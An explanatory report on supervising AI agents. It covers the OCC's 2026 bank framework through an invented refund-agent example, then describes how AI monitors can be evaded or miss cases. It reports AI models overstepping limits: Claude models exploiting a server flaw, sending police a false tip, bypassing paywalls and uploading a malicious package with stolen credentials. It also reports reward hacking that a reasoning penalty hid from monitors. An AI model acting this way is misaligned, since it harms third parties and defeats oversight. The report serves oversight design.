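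The framework guides the OCC's examiners and sets no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves. Many probably will anyway, so that they can prepare for what examiners may ask. Within two weeks, Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, was advising banks to review their controls, particularly over agents that can change account records or execute transactions. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports that banks can start by writing down what their AI tools are allowed to do, which customer data the tools can reach and who can shut them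 down.

A risk officer can tell the business what an examiner is likely to ask, but the business can correctly reply that no rule requires a particular answer.

### Consequences before complexity

The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify each use of AI by those consequences, by how much authority it has given the software, and by how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The simple agent's mistakes move money, while an employee reads the model's drafts and can catch errors.

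The April guidance sorts software almost the opposite way. It would have excluded Knight Capital's router because the router only followed fixed rules, even though a ranking by consequences would have placed it near the top.

Complexity still affects which controls will work. An engineer can read a simple agent's rules and test every branch, but nobody can do that with a language model. Two agents with the same powers could do the same damage, but the bank can be much surer how the simple one will behave. The framework partly allows for this difference. Morrison Foerster lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use, along with reversibility, data sensitivity and the breadth of the agent's permissions.

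Banks also have to decide what counts as a consequence. Wrongly refunding a $30 fee is trivial, so a bank that judges a refund agent by its typical action will rate it low-risk. It would be better to judge the agent by how much money it could lose, or how many customers it could mistreat, before anyone stopped it.

The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests more independent validation and more direct human oversight for uses with higher consequences, so a business unit that sets the tier for its own uses of AI can reduce the scrutiny it receives. The second line should at least confirm the tier, and confirm it again when the agent gains a new power.

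Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate appetite for it. This is mostly sensible, because a bad loan costs the same whether a person or software approved it, and credit officers understand bad loans. But one agent can raise payment, privacy and consumer-law risks together, and each specialist team may assume that another is handling them. Two compliance teams at Citigroup made that mistake with trade surveillance. In a comment on the April guidance, American Banker usefully suggests testing whether a bank can name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first.

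### What a second line would approve

Suppose a national bank lets an AI agent handle requests for refunds of account fees. The agent reads the customer's message, compares it with the account record, decides, and writes a reply. It can refund up to $200. It deals with 4,000 requests a day within that limit, grants 80% of them, and pays $30 on average:

4,000 × 0.8 × $30 = $96,000 a day

Another 200 requests a day are for larger sums and go to a person.

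Before release, and again after a material change, a bank may document the agent's purpose and limits. Morrison Foerster lists what the document could include, and for this agent the entries might look like this:

| What the bank may document | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| What it is designed to do | Refund fees that the bank charged in the last 90 days |
| What it is not designed to do | Handle disputed purchases, loan terms or compensation |
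| Who or what may invoke it | A customer logged in to the bank's app |
| Data and systems it may reach | That customer's fees and messages, and no other accounts |
| Actions it may take | Credit up to $200 to the account that paid the fee, and send a reply |
| What leads to human review or suspension | A larger request, a mention of fraud, or a breached cap |

The refunds team would write the entries and the second line would approve them. The framework also suggests keeping a complete inventory and requiring approval at meaningful points in a system's life, when the second line could stop the system from going ahead.

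The officer's most useful question is where each limit is enforced. The rule that money goes only to the account that paid the fee could be written in the agent's instructions or built into the payment system as a check. A customer might persuade the agent to ignore an instruction, but if the payment system accepts only the original account, the agent cannot send the money elsewhere. The second line should approve the release only when software outside the agent enforces every limit on money and data as a hard block.

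### What it would cap

The $200 limit alone would let a faulty agent pay out $800,000 a day if it granted every request at the maximum. A daily cap of $150,000 would stop it after 750 refunds, or about four and a half hours if requests arrived evenly. An hourly cap of $8,000, twice the average hour's refunds, would stop it after 40 refunds, or about 14 minutes, though the bank would have to raise the cap at busy times. The block has to stay on until a person clears it, because if it reset every hour, a faulty agent would keep paying out $8,000 an hour until it reached the daily cap.

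A smaller fault could stay under the daily cap. Normal refunds are $54,000 a day below the $150,000 cap, so the agent could waste about $1.6 million in a month without reaching it. No cap on payments will catch an agent that wrongly refuses refunds, since that fault saves the bank money at its customers' expense.

The bank could also hold each refund for two hours before crediting it. Few customers would mind, and at any moment staff could still cancel about 270 refunds, worth $8,000 in total. The agent could keep deciding continuously, but the delay would give staff some of the time for review that the credit officer had with the haulage loan. This helps only if someone notices the fault within two hours, and delaying the agent's replies as well would remove much of the appeal of a chat service.

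### What it would watch

The framework uses the familiar distinction between a human in the loop, who approves each action, and a human on the loop, who watches "with authority and practical ability to intervene", in Morrison Foerster's summary. The OCC lists both arrangements under its "control" and "oversight" headings, which fits, since live monitoring falls between the two. According to a footnote, AI helped to prepare the framework and a human reviewed, edited and approved it, which is a small example of a human in the loop.

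"Practical ability" is a demanding condition. The people watching Knight's positions could not have met it, because they had no way to stop the router from their screen. In the refund case, three people could approve the 200 larger requests, spending six minutes on each. For the other 4,000, the refunds team would watch the agent, and the second line would receive its own copy of the alarms and have authority to suspend the agent without asking the team.

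Monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause serious harm. Averages can hide problems that affect only a small share of requests. Suppose an agent receives 4,000 requests a day, 80 of them in Spanish, and normally refuses 20% of requests in any language. An update then makes it refuse 60% of the Spanish ones. That adds 32 refusals to the usual 800, raising the overall refusal rate from 20% to 20.8%. Nobody would notice, because chance alone moves the daily total by about 25 in either direction. A separate count of Spanish refusals would make the problem obvious, since it would rise from 16 to 48. The second line can require that count, but only if someone has thought to track refusals by language.

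Rare errors are harder for a reviewer to find. Suppose one reply in 20,000 wrongly tells a customer in financial difficulty that they can skip a loan payment, which happens about once every five days. A reviewer who reads 100 replies a day will need 200 days on average to find the first case, and by then about 40 customers will have received the same bad advice. Software could search every reply for mentions of loans and hold those replies for a person to check. That would catch most cases of this error, but not other kinds of bad advice.

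### What it would test, and how it would stop the agent

Risk staff could write 300 deceptive requests before release, such as a message claiming that a branch manager has already approved the refund. If none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar requests would. This is reassuring about occasional opportunists but much less so about organised fraud, because if each attempt has a 1% chance of working, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success and can then reuse the wording from other accounts. In May 2026 the OCC warned that AI can make fraud easier, lower the barrier to entry for attackers and increase the speed and scale of cyberattacks, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The bank should therefore limit how many requests and how much money each customer can have in a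 month, even if the agent passes every test.

Staff should also run each test more than once, because a language model can give different answers to the same message. If a trick works one time in ten, a single trial will miss it 90% of the time, while a set of 20 trials will miss it only 12% of the time. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC lets the scope, frequency and independence of the work depend on consequences, the rate of change, unpredictability, and reliance on models that a supplier keeps updating.

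The OCC framework therefore lets banks vary how independent their oversight is. It lists "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" as one of sixteen components that examiners may consider, but a bank that rates the refund agent as unimportant could leave most of the testing to the agent's developers. The European trading rules give firms less choice because they require an independent person to monitor every algorithm while it trades.

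For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system and keep serving customers. The last of these is easy to neglect. If people took over the 4,000 daily requests at six minutes each, the bank would need

4,000 × 6 minutes = 400 hours a day

which is 50 people working eight-hour days. If the bank has closed the department that used to do this work, suspending the agent leaves 4,000 customers a day without an answer. A risk officer with full authority might hesitate, and the business would have a strong argument for leaving the agent on until someone could prove it was faulty.

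A less disruptive fallback would make the switch easier to use. The bank could cut the agent's limit from $200 to $40, or temporarily replace the agent with a fixed rule that refunds a customer's first late fee of the year and queues other requests. The second line should ask for a fallback before it approves the release, while the refunds team still needs its consent.

### What it would not see

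Some customers will abandon the chat before making a request that the bank can count. Others will accept a polite refusal that was wrong. A reviewer can find the wrong refusals by deciding 100 requests a day without knowing what the agent decided, then comparing the answers. This catches mistakes that a second reading of the file would reveal, but if the account record is wrong, the reviewer will usually make the same mistake as the agent.

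The bank may also not know who or what is contacting it. Morrison Foerster mentions outside agents that interact through a bank's own channels. A customer's AI assistant could request a refund of every fee the customer has paid, and thousands of such assistants could double the number of requests in a week. The bank would see the messages but not the instructions behind them, so it could struggle to tell fraud from a popular new app. It could require a logged-in customer to confirm each request, but this would help only if the assistant could not do that too.

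### Other supervisors

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group published a playbook for examining AI in September 2026 (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). It contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Like the OCC, the states chose to guide examiners. This suits a fast-changing technology because an agency can revise a list of questions much faster than a rule. But two banks with identical refund agents may face different questions because one has a state charter and the other a national one.

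The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they fear that AI could cause serious disruption sooner than expected, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Banks need recovery plans because some failures will get past the limits and the people watching. In the refund example, the plan would cover the 50 missing staff and the work of finding everyone the agent had misled.

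That work depends on records. Serine (2026) points out in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?* that the EU's AI Act requires companies using high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. A fee-refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but the period is a useful benchmark. Under a six-month policy, the reviewer who needed 200 days to find the first piece of bad loan advice would have lost the logs from roughly the first two weeks. The second line should base the retention period on how long the slowest check takes to find a fault.

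### What banks do in practice

Public evidence on how banks control their agents is mostly indirect. The OCC writes that banks continue to deploy AI in new uses. Anand and colleagues, citing unnamed sources, report that three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been asking banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions show what worries the regulators, but they don't establish that banks have lost control.

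Serine, a co-founder of KLA Digital who previously worked at the bank BNP Paribas, says many companies have an AI policy, a review forum and perhaps an inventory, but none of these covers the front-line process where the AI system is already running. Serine adds that these companies describe the system's purpose in phrases such as "improve onboarding", which don't help someone investigating an incident. This is one practitioner's impression, offered without a survey or count, but it is plausible given how Knight reviewed its controls.

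A bank could provide better evidence by recording how often its second line restricted an agent, delayed its release or switched it off, and what the second line found. SR 11-7 recommended judging validators by a similar record. The bank could publish the totals without revealing anything about its customers.

### Whether the existing tools are enough

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that federal guidance stopped short of setting rules for AI but that examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely. The refund example supports much of this. Spending limits, restricted access, separate approval of large payments, independent sampling and a tested shutdown procedure are all older than AI agents, and together they would contain most of the losses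 the agent could cause.

Roval AI's blog post *SR 26-2 lands* makes the opposing case. It accepts that roles, policies and independent audit carry over to agents, but argues that model validation does not. Validators check whether an estimate is accurate, whereas an agent takes actions, and the bank needs to know whether each one is "authorized, reversible and bounded". The post is right about validation, but banks have long asked those questions about payments made by their clerks, and they can apply the same payment controls to agents.

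Actions that are authorised, reversible and bounded but still wrong are a harder problem. Examples include unfairly refusing a $30 refund and giving a refund to a customer who invented their story. When clerks handled such cases, banks relied on training, supervision and samples of their work. Sampling still works for an agent, but it has to be more frequent and better targeted, because one mistake can affect every customer who words a request in a certain way.

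Serine says the three-lines model comes under strain when AI stops helping employees and starts taking steps in a business process, but concludes that it still works if each line operates inside the process. The business decides where the software must stop and a person must take over. The second line sets the thresholds that trigger review and specifies which decisions staff must sample and what evidence the company must keep. Internal auditors then follow real cases from the request to the action and check whether the reviewer knew enough to disagree.

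This is a better division of work than a committee that approves AI policies, and the refund agent shows that a bank can carry it out. But Serine's test of whether a human can "stop, challenge or override the system" covers three powers, and a bank can have some without the others. The second line could stop the refund agent within a minute and take its time challenging the design, but it could override very few of the 4,000 daily decisions before customers read the replies. The three lines model works here because the second line gives up control of most individual decisions and takes responsibility for the limits, the samples and the switch. This arrangement would be much harder to defend for an agent whose single mistakes are serious, such as one that closes customers' accounts, and a person should approve each of that agent's actions.

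Harker's argument also depends on examiners having time to use their tools. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, said in September 2026 that he was limiting the number of days examiners can spend at banks. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the agency had earlier proposed raising the asset threshold for its heightened standards on risk governance by 1,300%, which would exempt most large institutions. The firm welcomed the proposal because it would give banks more freedom to design a framework that suits them. Risk managers have been more worried, and *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reports their warning that the United States is substituting auditors for supervisors, which could compromise independence. A risk officer who wants to suspend a profitable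 agent is in a stronger position if an examiner may soon ask why it is still running.

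## Unintended actions by AI agents at Anthropic, and what agents' records can show

The refund agent was an invented example. Most public information about real agents' mistakes comes from the companies that build them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by an outside evaluator, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 came from reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and three from its competitor OpenAI. The difference is probably due more to how much Anthropic publishes than to how badly its agents behave.

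Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites and servers. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

### What Claude did

The cases the report describes in detail came from harmless work such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*. Many happened during evaluations, in which a company gives a model the same task hundreds or thousands of times to see how it performs on average. Anthropic ran these on the live internet because searches for obscure facts are hard to imitate offline, and because it had to run public tests the way other companies do to get comparable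 scores.

| What Claude did | Example | Models involved |
|---|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Ran a scientific calculation on a university's server | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5 |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Sent an invented tip to the police | Claude Haiku 4.5, an unreleased research model |
| Reached data protected by an access token or a fee | Queried a state agency's database without paying | Claude Mythos 5 |
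| Used link-shortening services to get around a limit in its web tool | Shortened addresses that were too long for the tool | Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5 and others |

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. People who use agents generally want some persistence, but it is hard to write down in advance how much.

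### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. It filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). In a separate case, a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms to an unnamed government website, but it submitted them.

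Anthropic discovered the false tip more than two months after it was sent, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the tip arrived, and most of that time passed before Anthropic discovered it.

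Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable" and reminded the company that these cases involve real victims and grieving families. The tip had been marked as spam and does not seem to have diverted any police resources.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the October cases as minimal. The police complained largely about not hearing of the tip for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). Both positions are reasonable. The harm was small, but not because of Anthropic's monitoring. A more convincing tip that named a suspect could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and Anthropic would have found out just as late.

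Anthropic thinks some of the cases might not have happened if the instructions had stated more clearly which sites the agent could use, what it could do there and where its network access ended. It also accepts that instructions can't be the only protection, because people give agents vague tasks every day.

### How the cases came to light

Anthropic's search began in July with cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks a practice system that should have no internet connection. Each run is recorded in a transcript, which includes the model's written reasoning, its actions and the responses it received. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had been online by mistake and had broken into real organisations' systems.

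Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a batch of transcripts. Staff found the batch in August while assembling records for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth break-in, which SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* dates to January 2026, about seven months earlier. Anthropic then searched far more widely for equally serious incidents, found none, and moved on to milder cases, including those in the October report.

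Outsiders noticed some of the problems independently:

| Incident | Who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Four break-ins during cybersecurity evaluations | Anthropic, the fourth about seven months late |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic, more than two months late |
| Use of link-shortening services | Anthropic, and also the operator of one such service, da.gd |
| Unsanctioned actions in a British cybersecurity test | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test |

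The institute, a government body, saw Claude Mythos 5 go beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and some of those actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report from the institute, so readers can compare the two accounts. No such comparison is possible for the October cases. The police could confirm that a false tip had arrived, but they learned its source only because Anthropic told them.

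Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the October report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Ten false forms in 10,000 runs would call for a different response than ten in 10 million, and readers can't tell which is closer. The British figure of nine in 43, or 21%, can't stand in for the missing rate because it comes from a test in which the model was asked to attack a system, with the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off.

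Sizov (2026) argues in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that Anthropic did not know in real time what its models were doing, since it took a later review to uncover these problems. That is a fair description of the summer, but by the end of August Anthropic had at least one live monitor for its tests.

### Why a limit on quantity would not have helped

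Knight Capital's router bought and sold 397 million shares by mistake, and Citigroup's trader entered an order for $444 billion. A size limit could have stopped either one, even if nobody understood the fault. But in Philadelphia, Claude submitted a single form, which even a limit of one form an hour would have allowed.

Most of the actions also looked ordinary on their own, because people routinely send tips to the police, shorten links and look up government records. The tip was wrong because it put invented information into a real form, and a network log would not have shown that the information was invented. The commands on the university's server are an exception, because security software can often recognise input that exploits a basic flaw.

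Limits on the kind of action would have been more useful. Anthropic could have let its test agents read web pages while separate software blocked every form submission outside an approved list of sites. This would have stopped the tip without anyone judging whether it was true. It would also have ruled out much of the test, since nobody can approve sites in advance for a task that begins with a random web page. And it might not have protected the state agency's database, because an agent can take data from a site without submitting a form.

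The people who received the forms could also have helped. European trading firms must be able to identify the algorithm behind each order and must always have someone on duty whom regulators can reach. If Anthropic's software had put the company's name and a telephone number on every form, the police could have called on 18 July.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This works like a hard block, except that it relies on a judgement about what the agent is doing, so it can block acceptable actions or miss ones it should block.

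In October Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It will keep access off until it confirms that its newer monitoring tools reliably catch the behaviour. Rijo reports that these tools blocked every case in the October report. That test was necessary but not hard, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. A better test would use new cases and count how often the tools block legitimate work.

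Anthropic switched off access before completing its investigation, whereas Knight failed to stop its router from trading while its engineers searched for the cause. In the meantime, Anthropic can't run web-search tests the way other companies do. The suspension covers only evaluations, but some of the cases came from Anthropic's internal use of Claude. Anthropic is now scanning records of that use as well.

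### How a penalty hid shortcuts from the record

To find cases like these, a reviewer can read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This reasoning seems to be better evidence than auditors have had before. Citigroup's records showed that a trader had dismissed 646 soft warnings, but not what the trader was thinking. But whether the reasoning is good evidence depends partly on how the company trained the model.

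Models learn many of their skills by trial and error. Software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the job, such as writing a program that passes its tests but does not really work. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it may help explain Claude's persistence. If training rewards a workaround once, the model may try similar ones elsewhere.

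Google discovered what can happen when training also penalises a model for writing about shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| Measure | Change during training |
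|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Terms related to shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

An auditor who searched the reasoning for these terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, but judging by the solutions, it appeared to have grown by a quarter.

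To see what this does to an audit, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that the number grew in line with the signs in its solutions. The shortcuts missing from the reasoning would then be

at the start: 1,000 × 0.112 = 112

at the end: 1,260 × 0.364 ≈ 459

A careful person who read all the reasoning would miss about four times as many shortcuts as before, although the number the model mentioned would fall only from 888 to about 801. Use of the related terms fell by 61%, which suggests that the model also used fewer of them for the shortcuts it still mentioned, so a word search would have deteriorated faster than careful reading.

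Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever applied the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in another model. Dragan and Popa (2026) use this result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

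If a bank fined traders for suspicious words in their messages but never looked at their trades, the messages would improve, but the trades might not. Training that rewards or penalises an agent's reasoning could have a similar effect, so a second line that reads this reasoning should ask the developer whether any part of training did so. If an agent suddenly reports fewer shortcuts after an update, the second line should check a sample of its finished work before reporting an improvement.

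The developer may not know how informative a model's reasoning is either. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this control did not exist yet.

### What actions show and reasoning does not

Written reasoning can still reveal things that no other record contains. In one of the cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to reach further systems. PyPI's security systems removed the package.

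The technology news site The Decoder reports that the model first wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then reasoned that it must still be in a simulation, partly because it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were not real. A log of its actions would show the upload and the stolen credentials, but not that the model had identified the problem before going ahead. Knowing that is useful to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

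But the reason a model gives may not explain its actions. Anthropic edited this model's transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then tested how the model would continue. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions, so its belief in a simulation was at most part of the explanation. A reviewer can run such a test without trusting the model's reasoning, as with Torres and colleagues' test for money-laundering alerts.

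The two kinds of record answer different questions:

| Question | Record of actions | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent send, and where? | A full answer, if the log is complete | Only what the model happens to mention |
| Was it allowed to? | An answer, if someone wrote the limits down | Sometimes evidence that the model noticed a limit |
| Why did it do it? | No answer | A possible reason, which may be incomplete or wrong |
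| Who was affected? | Part of the answer; the recipient knows more | Usually no answer |

People outside a company also hold records of its agents' actions. These records matter because a company's own alerts can fail together with the system that produces them, as happened at Citigroup. The police had their own copy of the false tip, with a date, and Anthropic's training and monitoring of Claude could not have changed it. But nobody outside Anthropic has an independent copy of the model's reasoning.

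A second line should therefore start with the actions. It could take a random sample of form submissions, payments and messages, decide whether the agent had permission for each, and only then read the reasoning. If reviewers read the reasoning first, a fluent explanation could persuade them before they have looked at what the agent did.

### AI reviewers and their errors

No human team could read all these records. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. At three minutes each, human reviewers would have needed

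9.2 million × 3 minutes = 27.6 million minutes = 460,000 hours

which is a year's work for about 230 people.

Anthropic also uses automated review outside evaluations. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists monitoring of internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and of proposed code changes. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says automated monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. Those rates are equivalent to fewer than 100 and fewer than two responses per million, respectively.

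These figures include only the cases the monitor detected. If it detects half of all cases, the true rates are twice as high, so a second line also needs to know how many cases the monitor misses.

Anthropic's large scan offers a little evidence on this, because it found all four known break-ins again. But a scan that recognised only half of such incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time:

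0.5^4 ≈ 0.06

The four cases were also alike, since they all came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic knew about them in advance. The result shows that the scan can recognise this kind of incident, but not how well it would recognise an unfamiliar one.

Reading a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside would not rule out a large number of problems either. If people read 3,000 of them and found nothing wrong, up to one in 1,000 could still contain a problem, or about 470,000 in all.

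It is more practical to plant invented incidents, as banks can do with surveillance alerts. If the scan found all of 300 planted incidents, Anthropic could be fairly sure that the scan misses fewer than 1% of similar ones. People who didn't build the scan should write the incidents, because its builders would tend to think of cases they had already designed it to find.

The one miss that Anthropic has described had a different cause. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the transcripts for its first scan, and the agent overlooked a batch that included the fourth break-in. Even a perfect reviewer would have missed that break-in, just as better surveillance rules would not have found the orders missing from JPMorgan's system. The remedy is also similar. A second line should get a list of all runs from a separate source, such as the computing bills, and check that each one reached the reviewer.

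### Whether a reviewer built on the same model is independent

Under the European trading rules, independence depends mainly on who reports to whom. An AI reviewer has no manager to please or bonus to lose, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent if both run on the same model.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 wrong actions, and a reviewer misses 10% of wrong actions in general. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, the reviewer will miss about 100. If whatever misled the agent also misleads the reviewer half the time, the reviewer will miss at least 500. Testing the reviewer on typical wrong actions would show only the 10% miss rate, so the company has to test it on wrong actions that this agent, or one built on the same model, has taken.

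The PyPI case suggests how an agent and a model reviewing its work could make the same mistake. The agent took the date 2026 as a sign that it was in a simulation. A second copy of the same model reading the transcript might accept that inference and record the upload as part of an exercise.

A reviewer might be expected to do better than the agent because it can see how the run ended, has no task to finish, and is instructed to look for faults. Claude models committed the four break-ins, and a scan that used Claude as its reviewer identified them again. Still, the reviewer might have a bias as well as a blind spot. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes case studies in which models protected another model, altered records or mislabelled a transcript. These give developers examples to measure against, but do not show how often a reviewer would do any of this in ordinary work.

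A company could have another developer's model review a sample of the same transcripts and send every disagreement to a person. This would probably catch some shared mistakes, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may share others. Even with a different model, the review is not an independent challenge if the agent's developers write the reviewer's instructions, set its threshold and receive its alerts. If the second line controls all three, even a reviewer built on the agent's own model can be useful, provided that people regularly measure what it misses.

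That measurement could also show whether a second model is worth using. Risk staff could give both models the same 300 planted cases, based on the agent's past faults, and compare the ones each misses. If each misses a different 30, the two together catch all 300. If both miss the same 30, the second model catches nothing extra, and people should review cases of that kind themselves.

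## Proposals for a second line inside AI companies

In a bank, the second line would plant test cases for an AI reviewer. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, found no public sign that the leading AI companies had adopted the three lines, although the largest technology companies did have internal auditors. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) suggests how they could do so.

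### Who would sit in each line

| Line | Members | Work | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief scientific or technology officer | Identify risks, test models, add safeguards | Chief executive and board |
| Second | Risk management team under a chief risk officer; legal and compliance team | Advise the first line, monitor it and challenge it | Chief executive and the board's risk committee |
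| Third | Internal audit, perhaps with an independent ethics board | Check the other two lines | The board's audit committee |

Schuett advises companies against giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. Safety researchers would also struggle to be independent, since many of them build the safeguards that a second line has to challenge. But they probably understand those safeguards best, so a company that leaves them out of the second line must find that expertise elsewhere.

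The main purpose of a second line is to close gaps in responsibility. Nobody may be responsible for a diffuse risk, two teams may each assume that the other is handling it, or the person in charge may lack the time or knowledge. For example, a product team might look after customers' agents while a security team looks for intruders, so nobody watches a research agent that gets out of its test environment.

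Schuett suggests that the second line track figures such as the number of incidents and the share of staff with training. Because the incident count also falls when monitoring gets worse, a company should report it alongside the share of planted incidents that its monitoring catches.

Schuett concedes that the structure achieves little without able and willing people, and that a second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. The article identifies who should challenge an agent's developers, but it deliberately leaves out how companies should assess and respond to risks, so it does not explain how anyone could keep up with the agent.

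### Auditing the overseers

Schuett (2023) argues separately for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks. Auditors could ask which dangerous abilities nobody had tested for, whether laboratory results predict behaviour in real use, and whether developers had played down a worrying result. Whistleblowers could also bring concerns to them, bypassing the management chain without revealing secrets outside the company.

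Audits would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors might have added weeks or months to that by finding flaws in the company's methods. Schuett thinks such a delay would be good for society, and possibly for the company.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical choices. Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between audits. Even a "rapid" review takes six to eight weeks, or 38% to 51% of the time between releases.

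They suggest matching audit frequency to how fast each thing changes. Annual audits suit governance, such as who may approve a release. Quarterly or half-yearly audits suit the riskiest areas, especially after an incident, and unscheduled reviews suit unexpected events. Automated tests can check logging and access controls continuously, much as the Siemens pilot checked settings, although someone then has to audit those tests.

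Access to information matters as much as frequency:

| Type of information | Examples | What auditors cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who is accountable |
| Procedural | Operating procedures, designs of controls | Whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | System logs, test results, model weights | Whether the software controls work |

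The technical information is the most dangerous to share, because a thief who copied the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run the model without safeguards. Gomez and colleagues recommend secure rooms, time limits and recorded sessions, and they would have an internal head of audit decide what outside specialists may see. If auditors still cannot get what they need, they should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

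This conflict is less serious for overseeing agents while they run, because an auditor can use logs and permissions alone to check whether a switch works or whether every run reached the monitoring system. Auditors would only test the switch, so someone else would still have to be on duty to use it.

### What the EU's code asks for

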